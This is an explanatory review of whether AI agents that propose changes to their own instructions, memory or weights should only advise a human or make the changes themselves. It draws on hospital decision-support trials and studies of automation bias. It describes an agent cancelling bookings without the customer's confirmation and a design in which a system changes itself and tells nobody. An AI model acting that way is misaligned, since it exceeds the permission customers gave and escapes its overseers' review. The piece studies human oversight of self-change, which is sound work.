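# Advisory-only and actuating designs for AI systems that recommend changes to themselves

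## What it means for an AI system to advise on its own changes or to make them

An AI agent is a program in which a language model holds conversations, calls software tools and writes to business systems on someone's behalf. Agents make ordinary mistakes, and companies that run many agents have begun to automate the repairs, using software that reads the record of an agent's past work, looks for the cause of a failure and drafts a correction. A self-change is a lasting change that an AI system proposes to its own instructions, memory, tools, code or weights (the numbers a model learns in training). The system's designers have to decide who puts the change into effect. In an advisory-only design, a person must make or approve the change. In an actuating design, the system makes the change itself, and a person may or may not have a chance to veto or undo it.

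Wang and Qi (2026), in *Recoverability and Verifier Strength*, give a small example. An airline runs a support agent, and the logs show the agent cancelling bookings without asking the customer. The platform that hosts the agent reads those logs and proposes to add a sentence to the agent's instructions: "confirm before any cancellation". In their version an AI judge approves the edit and the edit goes live, with no human author or reviewer. The airline could equally have sent the sentence to an employee and waited for an answer. (Whether the agent drafts the sentence or the platform around it does makes little difference here, so "the system" covers both.)

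The fault is easy to produce. *ReIn* (2026), a paper on how agents recover from errors in conversation, reprints the instructions from a common test of airline agents. They require the agent to list the details and get an explicit "yes" before it updates the booking database, and they name five kinds of update, from making a booking to editing baggage, but not cancellation. *GRADUS* (2026), which writes out the conditions for using each tool in a similar airline setting, includes a warning that the cancellation tool does not enforce confirmation, so the agent has to.

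### What the system can change

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent into a model and the scaffold around it, which holds the prompts, memory, tools and control logic. The cancellation fix could go into the model or any part of the scaffold.

| What changes | What it is | The cancellation fix, put there |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Notes from past sessions that the agent can look up later | A note that a customer complained about a cancellation she had not confirmed |
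| Instructions | The standing text that the model receives with every conversation | The sentence "confirm before any cancellation" |
| Tool definitions and skills | Descriptions of the functions the agent can call, and saved procedures for recurring jobs | A cancellation procedure whose first step is to ask |
| Surrounding code | The program that runs the model and passes its requests to the booking system | A check that blocks the cancellation until a "yes" is on file |
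| Weights | The numbers inside the model | Further training on conversations in which the agent asks first |

A sentence in the instructions makes the agent more likely to ask before cancelling, while a check in the code stops every unconfirmed cancellation for as long as the check stays in place. Ren and colleagues describe scaffold changes as typically faster and easier to reverse, and weight changes as slow, expensive and global in their effects. An agent trained to ask before cancellations may therefore start to handle baggage differently too.

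An adjustment counts as a self-change only if it lasts. If a customer writes "ask me before you cancel anything" and the agent complies until the chat ends, the agent is the same afterwards. Some systems make both temporary and lasting adjustments during the same run. *PILOT in the Loop* (Jiang, 2026) describes a system in which a supervising agent can redirect or abort a working agent in the middle of a job, and that correction may end with the job. The system, PILOT, also makes self-changes by turning the procedures and failures from the run into skills and memory for later use.

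### Seven designs, from recording to acting

Suppose the airline employs a maintainer to look after the agent, and the system has drafted its sentence. The system could then do any of the following, listed from least to most in how much happens without her involvement.

1. Record only. The system writes the proposal to a log, and she learns of it only if she opens the log.
2. Passive notice. The proposal appears on the page where she manages the agent, and her work goes on undisturbed.
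3. Interruptive alert. The proposal covers what she is doing until she answers or dismisses it. If she agrees, she still has to edit the instructions herself.
4. Approval required. The system prepares the new instructions and puts them live once she approves.
5. Opt-out default. The system announces that the sentence will go live tomorrow at noon, and it does unless she cancels.
6. Act and report with undo. The system adds the sentence at once, tells her, and keeps the old instructions so that she can restore them.
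7. Act without report. The system adds the sentence and tells nobody.

The boundary between advisory-only and actuating designs lies between requiring the maintainer's approval for a change and applying the change unless she opts out. If approval is required and the maintainer is on holiday, the new sentence waits, and the agent keeps cancelling bookings unasked until she returns. With an opt-out default, the new sentence goes live in her absence, whether it is good or bad.

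Products on sale in 2026 include both advisory-only and actuating designs. *Build a self-improving agent*, a customer guide from the software company Warp, describes a scheduled agent that studies how staff correct other agents and then opens a pull request (a formal proposal to change shared files) to revise those agents' skills. This design is approval required if a person does the merging. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduces a process called dreaming, which reviews past sessions and reorganizes an agent's memory. Developers can let dreaming update the memory automatically or review the changes first, so one product offers both designs. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes an audit log of every memory change and a way to roll back to an earlier version, which together provide most of what act and report with undo needs.

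A design that lets an AI system change itself without a person's approval is actuating rather than advisory-only, even if it includes an automated verifier, a test or judge that decides whether a change is good enough to keep. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind. The agent writes rules for its own future behaviour, and a separate program, which the agent cannot edit, decides which rules persist. This usefully limits the agent's power, but no person has to approve a rule before it takes effect, and a rule on trial already shapes the agent's behaviour while the program measures its effect.

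A hard stop is not one of the seven. It blocks a person's own action, and the person cannot click past it. An example would be a publishing tool that refused to accept the maintainer's instructions because they lacked any confirmation rule. Approval required, by contrast, lets her block the system's action. A hard stop presses a recommendation very forcefully, but the system has still changed nothing in itself.

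The ladder also grades an agent's autonomy over changes to itself rather than its autonomy in general. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, sorts agents by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. It treats the level of autonomy as a choice that developers make separately from how capable the agent is, and the same holds for self-change. But an agent can have wide autonomy in its work and none over changes to itself. The airline might let its agent cancel a thousand bookings a day unsupervised and still require a person to approve one new sentence in its instructions.

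### The ladder and the four stages of automation

Engineers faced a version of this choice long before language models. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits an automated task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A machine can do much or little of the work at each stage.

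In the airline case, the system gathers the logs, finds the pattern and drafts the sentence under all seven designs. Drafting the sentence is already part of choosing. The designs differ in who finishes the choice and who makes the edit. Under record only, passive notice and interruptive alert, the maintainer does both. Under approval required, she finishes the choice and the system makes the edit. From the opt-out default upward, the system does both, though she can use an opt-out to step in before the edit or an undo to step in after it. The four stages don't cover whether anyone is told about the change, so the model doesn't distinguish acting with a report from acting without one.

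An older scale has ten levels, from a computer that offers no help to one that acts entirely on its own. In the version on SKYbrary, an aviation safety library, the computer recommends one course of action at level 4, carries it out if the human approves at level 5, and gives the human a limited time to veto it at level 6. At level 7 it acts and always tells the human afterward, and at level 8 it tells the human only if asked. The upper part of the ladder follows these steps closely, but the lower part departs from the older scale, which has only one level for recommending a single action, however quietly or insistently the computer does so. When a system recommends changes to itself, that difference matters enough to need separate designs.

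Jamieson and Skraaning criticize such scales in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*. They doubt that levels of automation predict much about performance in complex workplaces, and they question whether the existing data can support design decisions there. Their objection applies to any claim that each step up or down a scale must make a system safer or faster. The scales can still be used to name designs, but trials are needed to show whether an opt-out default does better than a request for approval.

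### Delivery and execution

The ladder combines two separate questions: how a recommendation reaches the person and who carries it out. People who argue about AI systems often conflate them too.

Who makes an edit and how prominently the system alerts people to it can vary separately. A request for approval can sit in a queue, as a pull request does, or cover the screen. The notice before an opt-out default takes effect can be a line in a weekly email or a phone call. Requiring approval settles who makes the edit, but the designer still has to decide how prominent the request should be.

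How a recommendation is delivered and who carries it out are separate questions that need different experiments. A hospital that shows some doctors a passive notice and others an interruptive alert is testing delivery, because the doctor writes the order in both groups. A comparison between cars that warn of a collision and cars that brake tests execution. If interruptive alerts doubled the number of maintainers who add the confirmation sentence, that would be a reason to interrupt them. It would not show whether the system should add the sentence itself, because the interrupted maintainers still read the proposals and some of them rejected bad ones.

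### Errors, uptake and accountability

Three measurements recur in the evidence, and each needs some care in the counting.

People who work with recommendations characteristically make two kinds of error: commission errors, where they do something wrong because the system recommended it, and omission errors, where they fail to act because the system didn't prompt them. Suppose the maintainer approves the confirmation sentence because the system recommended it, and the agent then asks for a "yes" from customers who have already given one. If some of them close the chat and their bookings stand, she has made a commission error. *GRADUS* provides a likely example of an omission error. Under the airline's rules, a customer who changes her plans cannot cancel an uninsured economy booking more than a day old, but she can if she first upgrades it to business class. Suppose the airline would want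 that route closed and customers' use of it appears in the logs, but the system proposes nothing. A maintainer who has stopped reading the logs because she expects proposals will miss the problem.

Both definitions use the word "because", so a test has to show that the system's proposals caused the error. Some maintainers would have written the bad sentence or overlooked the upgrade route without them. The test can give one group the logs with the proposals and another group the logs alone. If the first group makes more bad edits than the second, the extra ones are commission errors. If it misses more faults, the extra misses are omission errors.

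When the system acts by itself, there is no reviewer to make either error, so evaluation looks at which changes go live and what they do. It needs to cover more than the fault that prompted each change. Tayebati and colleagues had their program re-run past sessions under each proposed rule, including sessions where something had gone well before. Of 383 rules that the program rejected on this evidence, 211 had fixed the failure that prompted them but made something else worse. Counting only unasked cancellations would have scored all such rules as successes. These figures cover only rejected rules, so they don't give the rate among all proposals. Each round also replayed five sessions at most, so chance will account for some of the apparent damage. When Wang and Qi re-ran an airline agent without changing it, the outcome differed on about 8% of tasks.

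Uptake is the share of recommendations that lead to the recommended action, not just to a click of agreement. For example, a maintainer might see 50 proposals in a quarter as interruptive alerts and click "agree" on 36. If 30 of the changes are in the agent's live instructions a month later, uptake is 60%, not 72%. Higher uptake isn't always better. If 10 of the 50 proposals were harmful and 4 of those are among the 30 adopted, persuading her to accept more might only add more bad changes. Uptake is also much less informative when the system makes the changes itself, because every proposal that passes its own checks goes live unless someone objects. The number of changes people veto or undo is more useful in that case, but it is hard to interpret, since a maintainer who never undoes anything may be satisfied or may have stopped looking.

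Accountability is harder to measure. One workable measure is the share of live changes for which the airline can reconstruct which conversations prompted the change, who or what approved it, when it went live and what the instructions were before. Wang and Qi's platform keeps such a record for every change it deploys. It also logs the cases it holds for a person to decide, with the reason for each. With a record like that, the airline could tell a customer whose cancellation failed which edit caused it. The record would not settle whether the airline, the platform or the maintainer who approved the edit owes her the fare, because that is a question of law and contract.

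## How strongly to press a recommendation: notices, interruptions, hard stops and opt-out defaults

Most of the evidence on how hard to press a recommendation comes from hospital trials of clinical decision support, software that compares each order a doctor types with the patient's chart and shows a warning if the two conflict. The software recommends changes to a patient's care and never to itself, so the trials bear on self-change only by analogy. But like the airline's maintainer, a doctor who gets an alert is in the middle of something else and may know things about the case that the software has no record of.

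Most of these trials test delivery rather than execution. The exceptions are the trials of opt-out defaults, in which the software places the order.

### A line in the margin or a box over the work

In *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening*, Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues (2025) tested two ways of prompting clinicians to screen patients for suicide risk. They ran the study in neurology clinics at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, where screening was not universal. As each patient checked in, a statistical model estimated the risk of a suicide attempt in the next 30 days. If the estimate reached 2%, the record system picked one of two displays at random. Over six months, 596 of 7,732 visits met that threshold.

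The passive notice was the phrase "elevated suicide risk score" in the patient summary panel. Hovering over it opened a box with options to act. In the interruptive version, the same box opened automatically on top of the record, and the phrase stayed in the panel after the clinician dismissed the box. The groups therefore differed only in whether the box opened automatically.

Clinicians decided to screen in 121 of the 289 visits with a pop-up (42%) and in 12 of the 307 visits with only the notice (4%). The rate was about 11 times as high with the pop-up. The 18-fold difference that Walsh and colleagues describe is the ratio of the odds.

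Clinicians recorded those decisions with a click, and two members of the team then read the notes of every visit for evidence that someone had assessed the patient's risk. They found it for 63 visits in the pop-up group (22%) and 11 in the notice group (4%). There was therefore evidence of follow-through for 52% of the decisions in the pop-up group and 92% in the notice group.

The few clinicians who spotted a phrase in a side panel and hovered over it were probably already inclined to ask, so this is not evidence that quiet notices make people more conscientious. There were also only 12 of them, so a single lapse moves the figure by eight points. The pop-up presumably reached people like that too, plus many who were less keen. It produced roughly 109 more decisions than the notice and 52 more documented assessments, or about one assessment for every two extra clicks. Counting only clicks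 would have overstated the benefit by a factor of two, though the benefit was still large.

It is uncertain what happened after the other 58 decisions in the pop-up group. Some clinicians may have clicked just to clear the screen. Others may have meant to ask but run out of time, or asked without recording it. Most of the 40 comments that clinicians typed into the alert concerned whether they had screened the patient and whether the result was negative, so a few of the missing assessments may have taken place.

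An alert's design can itself create a gap between accepting a recommendation and acting on it. In *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (Khan and Schnipper, 2026), a clinician at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston complained of alerts that make clinicians confirm a problem and then go back to an earlier screen to fix it. The clinician thought the alerts that work best bring up the order ready to sign. The difference between these two designs is close to that between an interruptive alert and a request for approval.

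Walsh and colleagues also looked at visits to the same clinics a year earlier, when there were no alerts. Among patients at similar predicted risk, they found documented assessments in 64 of 832 visits, or 7.7%. The pop-up group's rate of 22% was nearly three times that. But this comparison wasn't randomized, and the clinics changed in other ways between the two years, because the team ran seminars, sent emails and made a training video before the trial.

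Oddly, the passive notice did worse than having no alert at all the year before. The two years may simply have differed. Another possible explanation is that Walsh and colleagues randomized visits rather than clinicians, so the same neurologist could see both displays in one morning. A neurologist who has learned that high-risk patients come with a pop-up may take the lack of one as reassurance, which would be an omission error. The trial would then underestimate what a notice can do in a clinic that uses nothing else, though it can't confirm or exclude this explanation.

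In *Interruptive Versus Noninterruptive Clinical Decision Support*, Blecker, Pandya and colleagues (2019) observed twelve clinicians at NYU Langone Health working through an invented case of a patient with heart failure who was in hospital for another reason. The clinicians used both a pop-up and a sidebar link that recommended an ACE inhibitor, a standard drug for heart failure. Seven of the twelve did not quickly notice the link, and the researchers had to point it out. The pop-up was hard to miss, but clinicians could easily ignore it. "I just barely breeze right through it and just hit dismiss," one said of such alerts. Some wanted a sidebar link that turns into a pop-up only if nobody has opened it by the end of the day.

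In real use, the pop-up had a modest advantage on this recommendation. Over 958 hospitalizations, 79.6% of patients whose doctors got the pop-up went home on an ACE inhibitor or a close substitute, against 74.2% of those whose doctors got the quiet version. This gap of about five points is far smaller than the one at Vanderbilt, and much of the reason must be that there was less room for improvement. About three-quarters of the heart failure patients went home on one of these drugs even with the quiet version, whereas the neurologists rarely asked about suicide unless pressed to.

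An alert can also demand a response without being any easier to see. Warfarin, a blood thinner, is risky to combine with non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs (NSAIDs), a family of common painkillers. Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010), in *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*, assigned 1,963 clinicians to either a commercial warning about the combination or a custom-built warning that they had to answer. Clinicians dropped the order after 25% of the alerts that required an answer and 28% of those that didn't. The margin of error allows for a modest benefit or a modest harm, but requiring an answer clearly did not change prescribing much.

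The trial's registry entry, which Syfrah (2009) reproduces, offers a likely explanation. The "passive" warnings in the comparison group were also message boxes, and the custom alert added a request for the prescriber's reason for overriding it, so clinicians in both groups got a warning while ordering. The Vanderbilt clinicians who got no pop-up had only a phrase in a panel, which a busy person can overlook. Perhaps most of the gain from interrupting people comes from making sure they see the recommendation, and asking them to justify an override adds little. But two trials with different subjects, some fifteen years apart, are weak evidence for a general rule.

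Timing matters as well as prominence. EHRIntelligence reported on a randomized comparison at more than 60 cardiology clinics in 2022. A banner in the patient's record raised prescriptions of a life-saving heart failure drug more than a monthly email did. Cardiologists saw the banner when they had the record open and could act on it.

### Blocking the order

Strom's group also tried a much stronger intervention at the University of Pennsylvania's hospitals, this time for warfarin and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, which together make bleeding much more likely. Penn Medicine, the university's health system, calls the intervention a "nearly hard stop". It blocked the order unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both drugs.

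Nearly 2,000 clinicians took part. Some worked with the block and the rest with the hospitals' existing arrangement, in which a pharmacist intervened. Clinicians gave the desired response to 57.2% of the alerts with the block and 13.5% under the existing arrangement. The university's ethics board ended the trial after about six months because four patients in the group with the block had gone without warfarin or the antibiotic when they needed it. According to Penn Medicine, none of the four came to harm.

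Success was measured by the "desired response", which meant that the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. By that measure, a doctor who gave up on an antibiotic that her patient urgently needed counted as a success. Some patients need both drugs, and Strom mentions that people with HIV can be among them. About 300 patients a year at the hospitals still received both, even with a pharmacist phoning to query each case. A block that raises uptake by making disagreement tedious will also raise it for patients who need both drugs.

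The nearly hard stop fired 194 times, and about one firing in fifty led to a delay serious enough for the board to act on. The results cover orders and delays but not bleeds, so they don't show whether the block prevented enough bleeding to justify those delays. The board had not expected them. It had at first refused to approve the trial because it thought the block would so obviously work that giving some patients only the pharmacist would be unethical.

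The two warfarin trials had comparison groups too different to support the conclusion that asking for a reason achieves nothing while a real obstacle quadruples compliance. The share of desired responses was 28% in the comparison group that had a message box and 13.5% in the one that had a pharmacist.

### Placing the order unless somebody objects

With an opt-out default, the doctor who disagrees is the one who has to make the effort.

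*Default palliative care consultation for seriously ill hospitalized patients* (Courtright, Madden and colleagues, 2024) tested an opt-out default in 11 US hospitals between 2016 and 2018. Palliative care specialists treat symptoms and help patients decide what care they want near the end of life, but doctors often call them late or never. For patients aged 65 or over with advanced lung disease, dementia or kidney failure, the record system placed an order for a consultation, which the doctor could cancel. The hospitals switched from ordinary ordering to the default at staggered times, so each supplied data on both. The main analysis covers 24,065 patients who stayed at least three days.

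The share of patients who saw a palliative care team rose from 16.6% to 43.9%, and those who saw one did so sooner, 3.4 days after admission instead of 4.6. Patients in the default group were also more likely to go on to hospice care and to leave hospital with a do-not-resuscitate order. Length of stay, which Courtright and colleagues had chosen as their main measure, did not change. Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, gives the figures as 4.9 days with the default and 5 without. Deaths in hospital were similar in the two groups.

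Even with a default order for every eligible patient, more than half of them did not get a consultation. Doctors cancelled some of the orders, and the rest still needed specialists with time to carry them out, but the hospitals did not have to hire more specialists. This is another case where accepting a recommendation did not guarantee that anyone acted on it, so counting the orders left standing would give a much higher figure than counting the patients seen.

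Defaults had a similar effect in cancer clinics. In *Algorithm-Based Palliative Care in Patients With Cancer*, Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues (2025) used an algorithm to identify 562 people with advanced cancer at a community oncology network, and placed default orders for palliative care consultations for some of them. Consultations took place for 44% of the patients with default orders and 8% of the others. Patients with default orders were also less likely to receive chemotherapy or other systemic drugs at the end of life (6% against 16%). Clinicians who opted out had to justify it. Strom's NSAID alert also included a request for justification, with no visible effect, so the effect in the cancer trial probably came from the default rather than from having to justify opting out, although the trial did not test them separately.

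Both trials concern specialist consultations, which are unusually low-risk because a consultation is a conversation with another professional, and the patient or the doctor can still reject the advice. A default is harder to justify when the action itself can hurt someone, and neither trial provides evidence about such actions.

### How many alerts, and how many of them people ignore

Each trial above tested one alert, but clinicians at work get many. Khan and Schnipper collect earlier measurements of this load. At one large academic health system, interruptive alerts fired 53,106 times a month on the inpatient wards and took up about 71 hours of clinicians' time. That is just under five seconds per alert, enough time to dismiss it but do little else. Critical care patients generate around 100 alerts a day. In some studies, clinicians ignored as many as 96% of alerts.

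Hospital staff who see too many warnings stop reading them, which is called alert fatigue. The equivalent for people who approve an AI agent's actions is approval fatigue, in which they scrutinize requests less as they answer more of them. Khan and Schnipper's interviews at Brigham and Women's suggest why the number of alerts doesn't fall. The committees that decide on new alerts worry about the one case that slips through, and an alert is the easiest response to a safety incident or a new regulation. Staff seldom retire old alerts. One information systems employee said that an alert that clinicians accept even 20% of the time counts as a really good one. Khan and Schnipper interviewed only 22 people, and half of those were clinicians whom colleagues had suggested as likely to be interested, so the interviews indicate which complaints exist but not how common they are.

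Override rates are also easy to misread because they depend heavily on the denominator. In the heart failure trial, clinicians responded to only 1.7% of the interruptive alerts, but somebody responded at least once in 41% of the hospitalizations. The alert fired a median of 14 times per stay and needed only one person to deal with it. A low response rate per alert can mean that clinicians reject the advice, or that the software keeps showing it to people who were never going to act on it. Several of Blecker's volunteers complained about the second problem. Surgeons and doctors covering for a colleague did not think it was their place to start a heart drug, and they wanted to dismiss the alert for themselves while leaving it up for the patient's own team.

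### From better prescriptions to better health

When a doctor follows a recommendation, the patient benefits only if the recommendation was right and the action makes a difference. Far fewer studies measure whether patients benefit than whether doctors follow the recommendations.

Bell, Khimji and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, reviewed 69 studies of alerts that appear while a clinician is prescribing, and 84% of the studies reported better prescribing. The share was lower among randomized trials (8 of 13, or 62%) than among studies that compared a hospital before and after it introduced an alert, or followed its prescribing over time (50 of 56, or 89%).

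We would expect roughly this difference if some of the before-and-after improvements had other causes. Hospitals often install an alert just after noticing a problem, and are likely to be training staff and changing procedures at the same time. Only 12 of the 56 studies allowed for seasonal changes in prescribing. The randomized trials also had weaknesses, and only two of the 13 clearly concealed which group the next participant would join. With only 13 trials, a few different results would narrow the gap.

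Only 11 of the 69 studies reported what happened to patients, and seven of those found a benefit. The eight randomized trials counted as positive include the nearly hard stop at Pennsylvania, which improved prescribing but was ended by the ethics board. Counting trials by their effect on prescribing hides problems like this. The review also can't help much with the choice between a notice and an interruption, because none of its randomized trials used passive alerts alone.

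Researchers did follow the patients in studies of alerts for acute kidney injury, an abrupt drop in the kidneys' ability to filter blood. The condition has no symptoms of its own and doctors often miss it, so an alert might help. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults*, a report of a later trial, summarizes the earlier evidence. Seven of ten non-randomized trials found that patients did better with alerts, while three randomized trials showed less benefit and some signs of harm.

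The most worrying of those signs comes from *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021), which randomized 6,030 patients at six hospitals in Connecticut and Rhode Island. For half of the patients, a pop-up with a link to a set of low-risk tests appeared whenever a doctor or other prescriber opened the record. It kept appearing until that person agreed or disagreed with the diagnosis, which silenced it for 48 hours. For the other half, the system recorded the alerts without showing them. In all, the alert fired 226,316 times, or about 38 times per patient.

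The alert changed care slightly but made no clear difference to patients' health. With the alert, 38.4% of patients had an order for intravenous fluids within a day, against 34.8% without it, and doctors recorded the kidney injury on the patient's problem list in 70% of cases instead of 63%. Within two weeks, 21.3% of patients with alerts and 20.9% of those without died, needed dialysis or got worse.

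The results differed by type of hospital. At the four teaching hospitals, death rates with and without the alert were about the same. At the two non-teaching hospitals, 59 patients with alerts died (15.6%), compared with 33 without (8.6%). Before switching on alerts at any site where harm later appeared, Wilson and colleagues had decided to compare hospitals, which strengthens the finding. However, they grouped the hospitals into teaching and non-teaching only after they had the results, and the two non-teaching hospitals supplied only 765 patients. The changes in care that they measured did not appear to explain the deaths, so there is no known mechanism. Chance may have contributed, but a near-doubling of the death rate is hard to dismiss. The review boards had let the team enrol patients without consent because the alert seemed unlikely to affect anyone's welfare.

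One weakness of this alert is that it flagged acute kidney injury without recommending a proven treatment, because there isn't one for the condition in general. Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues (2023), in *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts*, then tested an alert for patients who had the injury and were taking a drug that could make it worse. According to MDedge's *EHR alerts flag acute kidney injury and avert progression* (2022), the trial had more than 5,000 participants, doctors with the alert stopped more of the drugs, and one subgroup of patients did better. A benefit in one subgroup is weak evidence on its own, but the result fits the idea that an alert should recommend a specific, useful action. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, pooled 13 studies with 41,837 patients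 and found no reduction in deaths. The injury progressed less often in patients with alerts, but they also received more dialysis.

### A language model with three levels of alert

All the alerts described so far use fixed rules or simple statistical models. Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi, has tested a large language model as the adviser. The display ranges from a passive notice to an interruptive alert, depending on how serious the problem seems.

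*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the tool, AI Consult, and a study of nearly 40,000 visits that Penda ran with OpenAI, which funded the study and helped analyse it. The clinicians were mostly clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship. Whenever a clinician finished a part of the patient's record and moved on, the software sent the record to GPT-4o, which returned a colour. Green showed a tick. Yellow showed a bell that the clinician could open or ignore. Red opened a pop-up that the clinician had to acknowledge before continuing, but she did not have to change anything.

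Penda reached this arrangement by trial and error. In an earlier version, clinicians had to click a button to get advice, and they did so in about 60% of visits. A version with only pop-ups had no way to show moderate problems. Without the green tick, clinicians waited in case a warning was coming. The designers also considered running the check only when the patient left for the pharmacy or the laboratory, but by then the clinician had usually explained the plan and found it awkward to take back.

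Penda randomly assigned roughly half of its clinicians to AI Consult and tracked the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the model's last rating of at least one part of the record was red. Penda could also calculate this rate for the other clinicians because the software ran silently for them. At the start the rate was 35–40% in both groups, so clinicians who had to acknowledge a red pop-up were leaving about as many problems in place as clinicians who never saw one.

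Penda then had managers and respected colleagues explain the tool and coach clinicians one to one. Each clinician with the tool received their own left-in-red rate and a ranking against peers, which surprised many of them. The rate in that group fell to 20%, while the other group's stayed at 40%. Engineers had also made the software faster during the first month, so the drop can't all be credited to the coaching.

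Error rates followed the same pattern. A panel of 108 doctors, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, rated the records of 5,666 visits. In the first month, clinicians with AI Consult made 4% fewer treatment errors than the others, a difference that could be due to chance. In the main period that followed, they made 13% fewer treatment errors and 16% fewer diagnostic errors. The drop in treatment errors amounts to one fewer for every 14 visits. These clinicians also seem to have learned from the alerts, since the share of their visits in which the model's first rating was red fell from 45% to 35%.

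The study can't separate the effect of the tool from that of the management campaign, because only the clinicians with AI Consult received personal scores and coaching on them. The doctors on the panel also saw only the written record, so a clinician who responded to an alert by writing fuller notes would look better to them even if she treated the patient exactly as before. Errors in taking the patient's history, where good notes matter most, fell by 32%, more than any other kind. But the AI Consult group also prescribed fewer wrong medicines, which is harder to attribute to note-taking.

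When Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those whose clinicians had AI Consult said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of other patients. The difference was not statistically significant, and about 60% of patients gave no answer.

A second trial of AI Consult took patients' health as its main measure. The trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned the tool to 52 of 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Experts judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days. According to ReachMD, it had failed for 2.2% of patients with AI support and 2.0% of those without. The University of Birmingham's announcement, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*,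 says the tool is safe and improved clinical decisions, with no significant change in how patients fared.

This null result does not rule out a modest benefit. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover whatever the clinician does, so there were few failures to prevent. With a failure rate of 2%, a trial of this size could reliably detect only a reduction of about two-fifths, and probably not even that after allowing for patients who shared a clinician. It would almost certainly have missed the effect of a tool that prevented one failure in eight. The two trials do establish that a language model's advice, delivered with some care, can change what clinicians decide and write, but nobody has yet shown that it makes their patients healthier.

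### The trials side by side

The table lists comparisons from gentlest to most forceful, followed by the two kinds of trial that tested an alert against no alert. The weaker or usual arrangement comes first in each pair of figures. A dash marks a result missing from the published summary.

| Comparison | Uptake | Harm | Outcome for patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive notice v pop-up, suicide screening (Walsh and colleagues) | Decisions to screen 4% v 42%; documented assessments 4% v 22% | None reported | No suicidal episodes recorded in either group; too small to test |
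| Message box v box that requires an answer, warfarin with NSAIDs (Strom and colleagues) | Order dropped 28% v 25% | – | – |
| Pharmacist v nearly hard stop, warfarin with an antibiotic (Penn Medicine) | Order dropped 13.5% v 57.2% | Treatment delayed in four patients; trial ended early | No injury from the delays; effect on bleeding not given |
| Ordinary ordering v opt-out default, hospital palliative care (Courtright and colleagues) | Consultations 16.6% v 43.9% | Deaths in hospital similar | Length of stay unchanged; more discharges to hospice |
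| Usual care v opt-out default, cancer clinics (Parikh and colleagues) | Consultations 8% v 44% | – | Systemic drugs at the end of life 16% v 6% |
| No alert v pop-up, kidney injury (Wilson and colleagues) | Intravenous fluids ordered 34.8% v 38.4% | Deaths at non-teaching hospitals 8.6% v 15.6% | Death, dialysis or worsening 20.9% v 21.3% |
| No adviser v tiered language model, Nairobi (Korom and colleagues) | Visits left in red 40% v 20% | No case in which the advice actively caused harm | Not feeling better 4.3% v 3.8%, not significant |
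| No adviser v the same tool, second trial (Agweyu and colleagues) | Better clinical decisions | University describes the tool as safe | Treatment failure 2.0% v 2.2%, not significant |

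## Whether a reviewer catches a bad recommendation

The trials of alerts mostly tested whether people would follow advice that was probably sound. An advisory-only design also depends on people rejecting bad advice. If the airline's system drafts a harmful sentence and the maintainer approves it, the sentence goes live a little later than it would have under an actuating design.

Researchers can't tell from everyday records how often reviewers miss a bad recommendation, because a bad change that nobody caught looks the same as a good one. They therefore give people deliberately wrong advice and count how many follow it. Many do, showing automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of checking it oneself.

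### Wrong advice in medicine

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews several experiments of this kind on doctors. In the starkest, by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. They believed a new AI product was suggesting a category for each one, but the researchers had made up the suggestions. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the product. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

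Inexperienced readers chose the correct category for 79.7% of mammograms when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced readers, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced readers. Experience helped a good deal when the suggestion was wrong, but even the very experienced readers got more than half of those mammograms wrong.

The experiment compares how radiologists did with right and wrong suggestions, not with wrong suggestions and none, so some of the gap comes from losing helpful advice rather than from being misled. Sánchez adds that no patient's health was at stake and that 12 errors in 40 is far more than a system in clinical use would make. The experiment shows that wrong suggestions can mislead radiologists, but it is a poor guide to how often that happens in a clinic.

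People can also overlook problems that the AI fails to flag. In another study that Sánchez covers, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI failed to flag, the readers spotted a median of 71% unaided and 39% with the prompts. Such misses are omission errors, like those of a maintainer who stops reading the logs. The study was small, though, and the researchers had included many difficult cases.

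Whether the advice comes from a machine or a person may not matter much. When researchers gave physicians identical wrong advice and attributed it to either an AI system or a human expert, the physicians' accuracy fell by a similar amount. The airline might therefore have the same problem if a colleague drafted the sentence for the maintainer to approve.

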